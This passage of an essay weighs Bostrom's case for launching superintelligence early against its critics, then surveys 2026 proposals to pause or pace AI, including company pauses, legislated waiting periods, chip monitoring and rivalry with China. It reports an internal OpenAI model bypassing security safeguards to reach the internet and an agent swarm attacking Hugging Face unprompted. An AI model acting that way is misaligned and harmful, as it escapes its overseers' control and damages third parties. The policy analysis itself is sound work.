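If treatments took thirty years to arrive and industry doubled every year, people would have to survive most of the conversion before they got any benefit, because thirty doublings are far more than the Earth can power. They would also have to stay safe afterwards. Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that all dangers together kill only 0.07% of people a year. If the machines' expansion killed another 1% a year, life expectancy would fall to 93 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 57%.

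If the conversion were certain to kill everyone, delaying it by a year would give people another year of ordinary life without postponing any medical benefit. One reader objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

A conversion that killed everyone would be irreversible, whereas people can end a delay when they learn more. Bostrom worries that a delay could also become permanent, because decision-makers who are neither old nor ill could keep postponing the launch. This is a real danger for people who need the cures soon, but people can still lift a ban after a century.

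### Consent, children and a disputed footnote

Häggström finds the case for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He suspects that people will use it to argue for haste, while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one moral view. He also thinks it ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

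On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. He thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the options and still make the final decision. He argued that people who would wait for their children's sake might also hurry for their parents' sake, so these wishes roughly cancel out. He set aside the wish for humanity to continue for a separate analysis, which he has not yet written, and said that the person-affecting view is not his whole moral outlook.

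That reply explains why the calculation might be useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. A surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused. People with five years left would also choose a different launch date from people with sixty. A vote wouldn't resolve that conflict, but it would at least give the people at risk a say.

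Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that on this view human extinction would be fine as long as everyone now alive had a happy life. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have bet everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on present citizens than on people in the distant future. A reader who agreed with Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people who were asked plainly did not find extinction uniquely bad.

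This evidence suggests that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but it doesn't suggest indifference. Even a little concern changes the best launch date. One reader reran Bostrom's first timing model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Assuming they would give up half made the delay at least 28 years in every case.

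The same reader objected to footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second monstrous, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors. The objection also applies at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in Bostrom's first timing model comes when the risk is 32%.

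Bostrom replied that the 97% came from his simplest model, which ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that people who care about equality might object more to a lottery that leaves a few with very long lives and everyone else dead. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population differs morally from allowing technological progress to continue.

The point about equality is a fair answer for people who care about how benefits are shared. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is much weaker here, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress to continue.

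## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to slow AI down, and when a pause would have to come

Bostrom's best launch dates assume that somebody is able to wait. How late people can leave that decision depends on how fast the transition goes. As a rough guide:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(size at which it is too late / size at which people notice)

If people notice a process when it is a hundredth of the size at which they could no longer stop it, they have 6.6 doublings left. That is more than six years for a robot economy that doubles every year, but only six and a half weeks for AI capability that doubles every week. Governments usually need longer than six and a half weeks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate, then another 20 months to come into force after it opened for signature in 1968.

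A pause meant to prevent a jump that takes only a few weeks therefore has to start before the jump, when nobody can prove it is needed. If AI expanded by building robot factories, there would be time to stop it later, once the evidence was visible, provided people still controlled the permits, the power supply and the armies. That control is doubtful in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because an AI is already advising most of the US government in 2028, when the factories have barely begun to multiply.

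### Stopping before the danger is visible

The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares urge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no end date. It would outlaw developing superintelligence anywhere, put AI chips under international monitoring and forbid research into more powerful methods. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. They would use the time, among other things, to make people more intelligent, so that somebody might eventually work out how to control AI.

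They propose such severe measures because they think AI could advance very quickly. If a system can go from useful to unstoppable within weeks, and nobody knows which training run will produce such a system, people have to stop well short of the dangerous level.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which sets no date, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. Häggström's demand for majority consent is close to the condition of public support.

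US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. An American law would bind only developers subject to US jurisdiction, while the treaty is meant to bind everyone.

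### Slowing down on the way up

Other proposals assume that AI capabilities will rise over months or years, during which people can still learn and react. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research, which Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying the world currently lacks. The letter does not itself impose any delay. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they argue that society "may need the option to buy time" for security, oversight and dealing with new risks. Their proposal makes sense only if the acceleration is slow enough for governments to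 finish building those tools in time.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He was worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

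Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the time would go to alignment research, understanding what happens inside models, testing, and running the companies more carefully. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and then pause rests on a similar idea.

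If he is right that current models resemble the dangerous ones, a year of delay now is worth more than a year in 2023 would have been. But if the dangerous ability comes from a new algorithm in a single step, lessons from earlier models may not apply, and a pause planned for the final stage could come too late. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not help a driver who can't see the edge.

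### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies have actually held something back. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The pause had no fixed length. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI used the time for safety and security work.

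On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company will extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

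A company can learn from a six-week pause only if the next model is still months away from being dangerous. Both pauses therefore depend on AI improving much more slowly, at least for now, than in Yudkowsky's jump.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

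A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement. As Ord found, that alone prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time. How much it slows things down depends on how quickly one model could otherwise build the next. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, each generation would take this many times as long as before:

| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
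|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 week | 3 | 10 | 14 |

The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep using the previous model for research. The design is still sensible, because the rule has little effect while progress is slow but would slow it greatly if the cycles shortened to weeks.

The 14-day wait is much harder to defend. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. So the law Amodei proposes might achieve his aim, but Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would not.

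Some critics think even the longer waits are too short. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, as saying nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will be. They fear companies would carry on as before with official approval.

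OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

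The proposal sets no length for the delay. It assumes that capability will rise in steps small enough to measure, with time to stop between them. Perplexity might not reflect some of those steps, since a model can become much more capable through later training or better tools without predicting text any better. The other tests would have to detect those gains.

### Rivals who keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026.

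How far a company falls behind during a six-week pause depends on the speed of progress. Its rivals end up 8% more capable than it is if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles weekly. A company can therefore pause alone without falling far behind only before the intelligence explosion. After that, a pause needs either an agreement or a law.

The same problem exists between countries. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Taking "an extra year or two" would use up that lead if China carried on at full speed. His plan therefore needs either Chinese cooperation or export controls on chips that slow China down by about as much, and he wants both. He calls stopping AI altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly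 because authoritarian states might then build it first.

President Trump's objection is also about winning. In September he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He answered calls for regulation by saying that the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

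David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accepts that losing control of superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but thinks people have exaggerated it far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as calling federal testing of new models a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects the queue to delay releases for years and says, "China's gonna win if we do this." He also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down.

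Sacks's point about China is strong against an American slowdown that China ignores, but much weaker against a joint one. Trump has taken a small step toward a joint slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI makes almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's about Anthropic's motives. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says the only federal bill the company has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. That is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, but it does not make the waiting period a worse idea.

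### Stockpiled chips, wasted time and other dangers

A pause in training could also make the next jump larger. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If companies stopped training for two years but kept buying enough chips to sustain that growth, the first run afterwards could be about 20 times larger than the last one before the pause. Runs would have reached that size by the same date without a pause, so the harm would come from skipping the models in between, which might have shown people what was going wrong.

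For a six-week pause, the same arithmetic gives an increase of less than 20%, which hardly matters. During a longer pause, companies with no new models to sell would probably buy fewer chips, and a treaty could limit chips as well as training.

A pause can also be wasted if its supporters can't say what researchers would do with the time, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal. Anthropic at least names tasks that outsiders can check, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It matters a great deal whether the work gets done, because people go on dying during a pause and the risks of war and engineered disease continue. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

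### Checking who has the hardware

In reply to the argument about rivals, supporters of a treaty say that large training runs are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A chip factory would be even harder to hide, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and all of them depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML.

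Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight chips, which use only about as much power as an electric shower. Inspectors could not find them from outside, so they would have to register each chip when it was made and track it afterwards. New chips would be much easier to track than the millions already sold.

Better algorithms would also weaken any limit on hardware. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need only eight after six and a half years. If training runs were frozen at their current size while algorithms improved at that pace, progress that would otherwise take five years would take about twelve, or less if AI speeds up the work on algorithms. The delay would be substantial but temporary, which explains why the treaty would restrict research too.

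### Rules for factories, replicators and space

None of these proposals limits robot factories, self-copying machines or claims on other planets. Amodei's principles, OpenAI's thresholds and the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September concern models and the companies that train them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the accord's latest milestones as an external auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill would prevent an AI-driven conversion by preventing superintelligence, but neither includes another safeguard in case that fails.

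Older proposals do address the machines. Freitas proposed a moratorium on free-living replicators, and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, published voluntary guidelines from 1999 onwards. Under these guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. That is a good rule against gray goo, but it would not slow an industrial explosion, because ordinary robot factories depend on mines, suppliers and a power grid, and so would already comply.

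A limit on factories would probably have to cover land or energy, which are easy to measure from outside. Such a limit would become urgent within about four years of the robot economy reaching full speed. Governments are willing to interfere with large construction projects. In November Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, but he did so to stay ahead of China. In *AI 2027*, the same rivalry leads the American and Chinese governments to waive the usual permits for robot factories.

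The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim planets and asteroids as territory, but it doesn't limit how much of Mercury anyone may remove. It also leaves open who owns material that a company digs up, and a 2015 American law lets US citizens keep and sell what they extract from asteroids. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have required international rules for such mining, but the US, Russia and China never joined it.

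Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes space governance among the problems to work on in advance, because whoever first controls resources in space might keep them. A country that expected to win the race would have little reason to share Mercury once its launchers were ready. Before then, no government can be sure that it will win, so each has some reason to accept limits that would also protect it if it lost.
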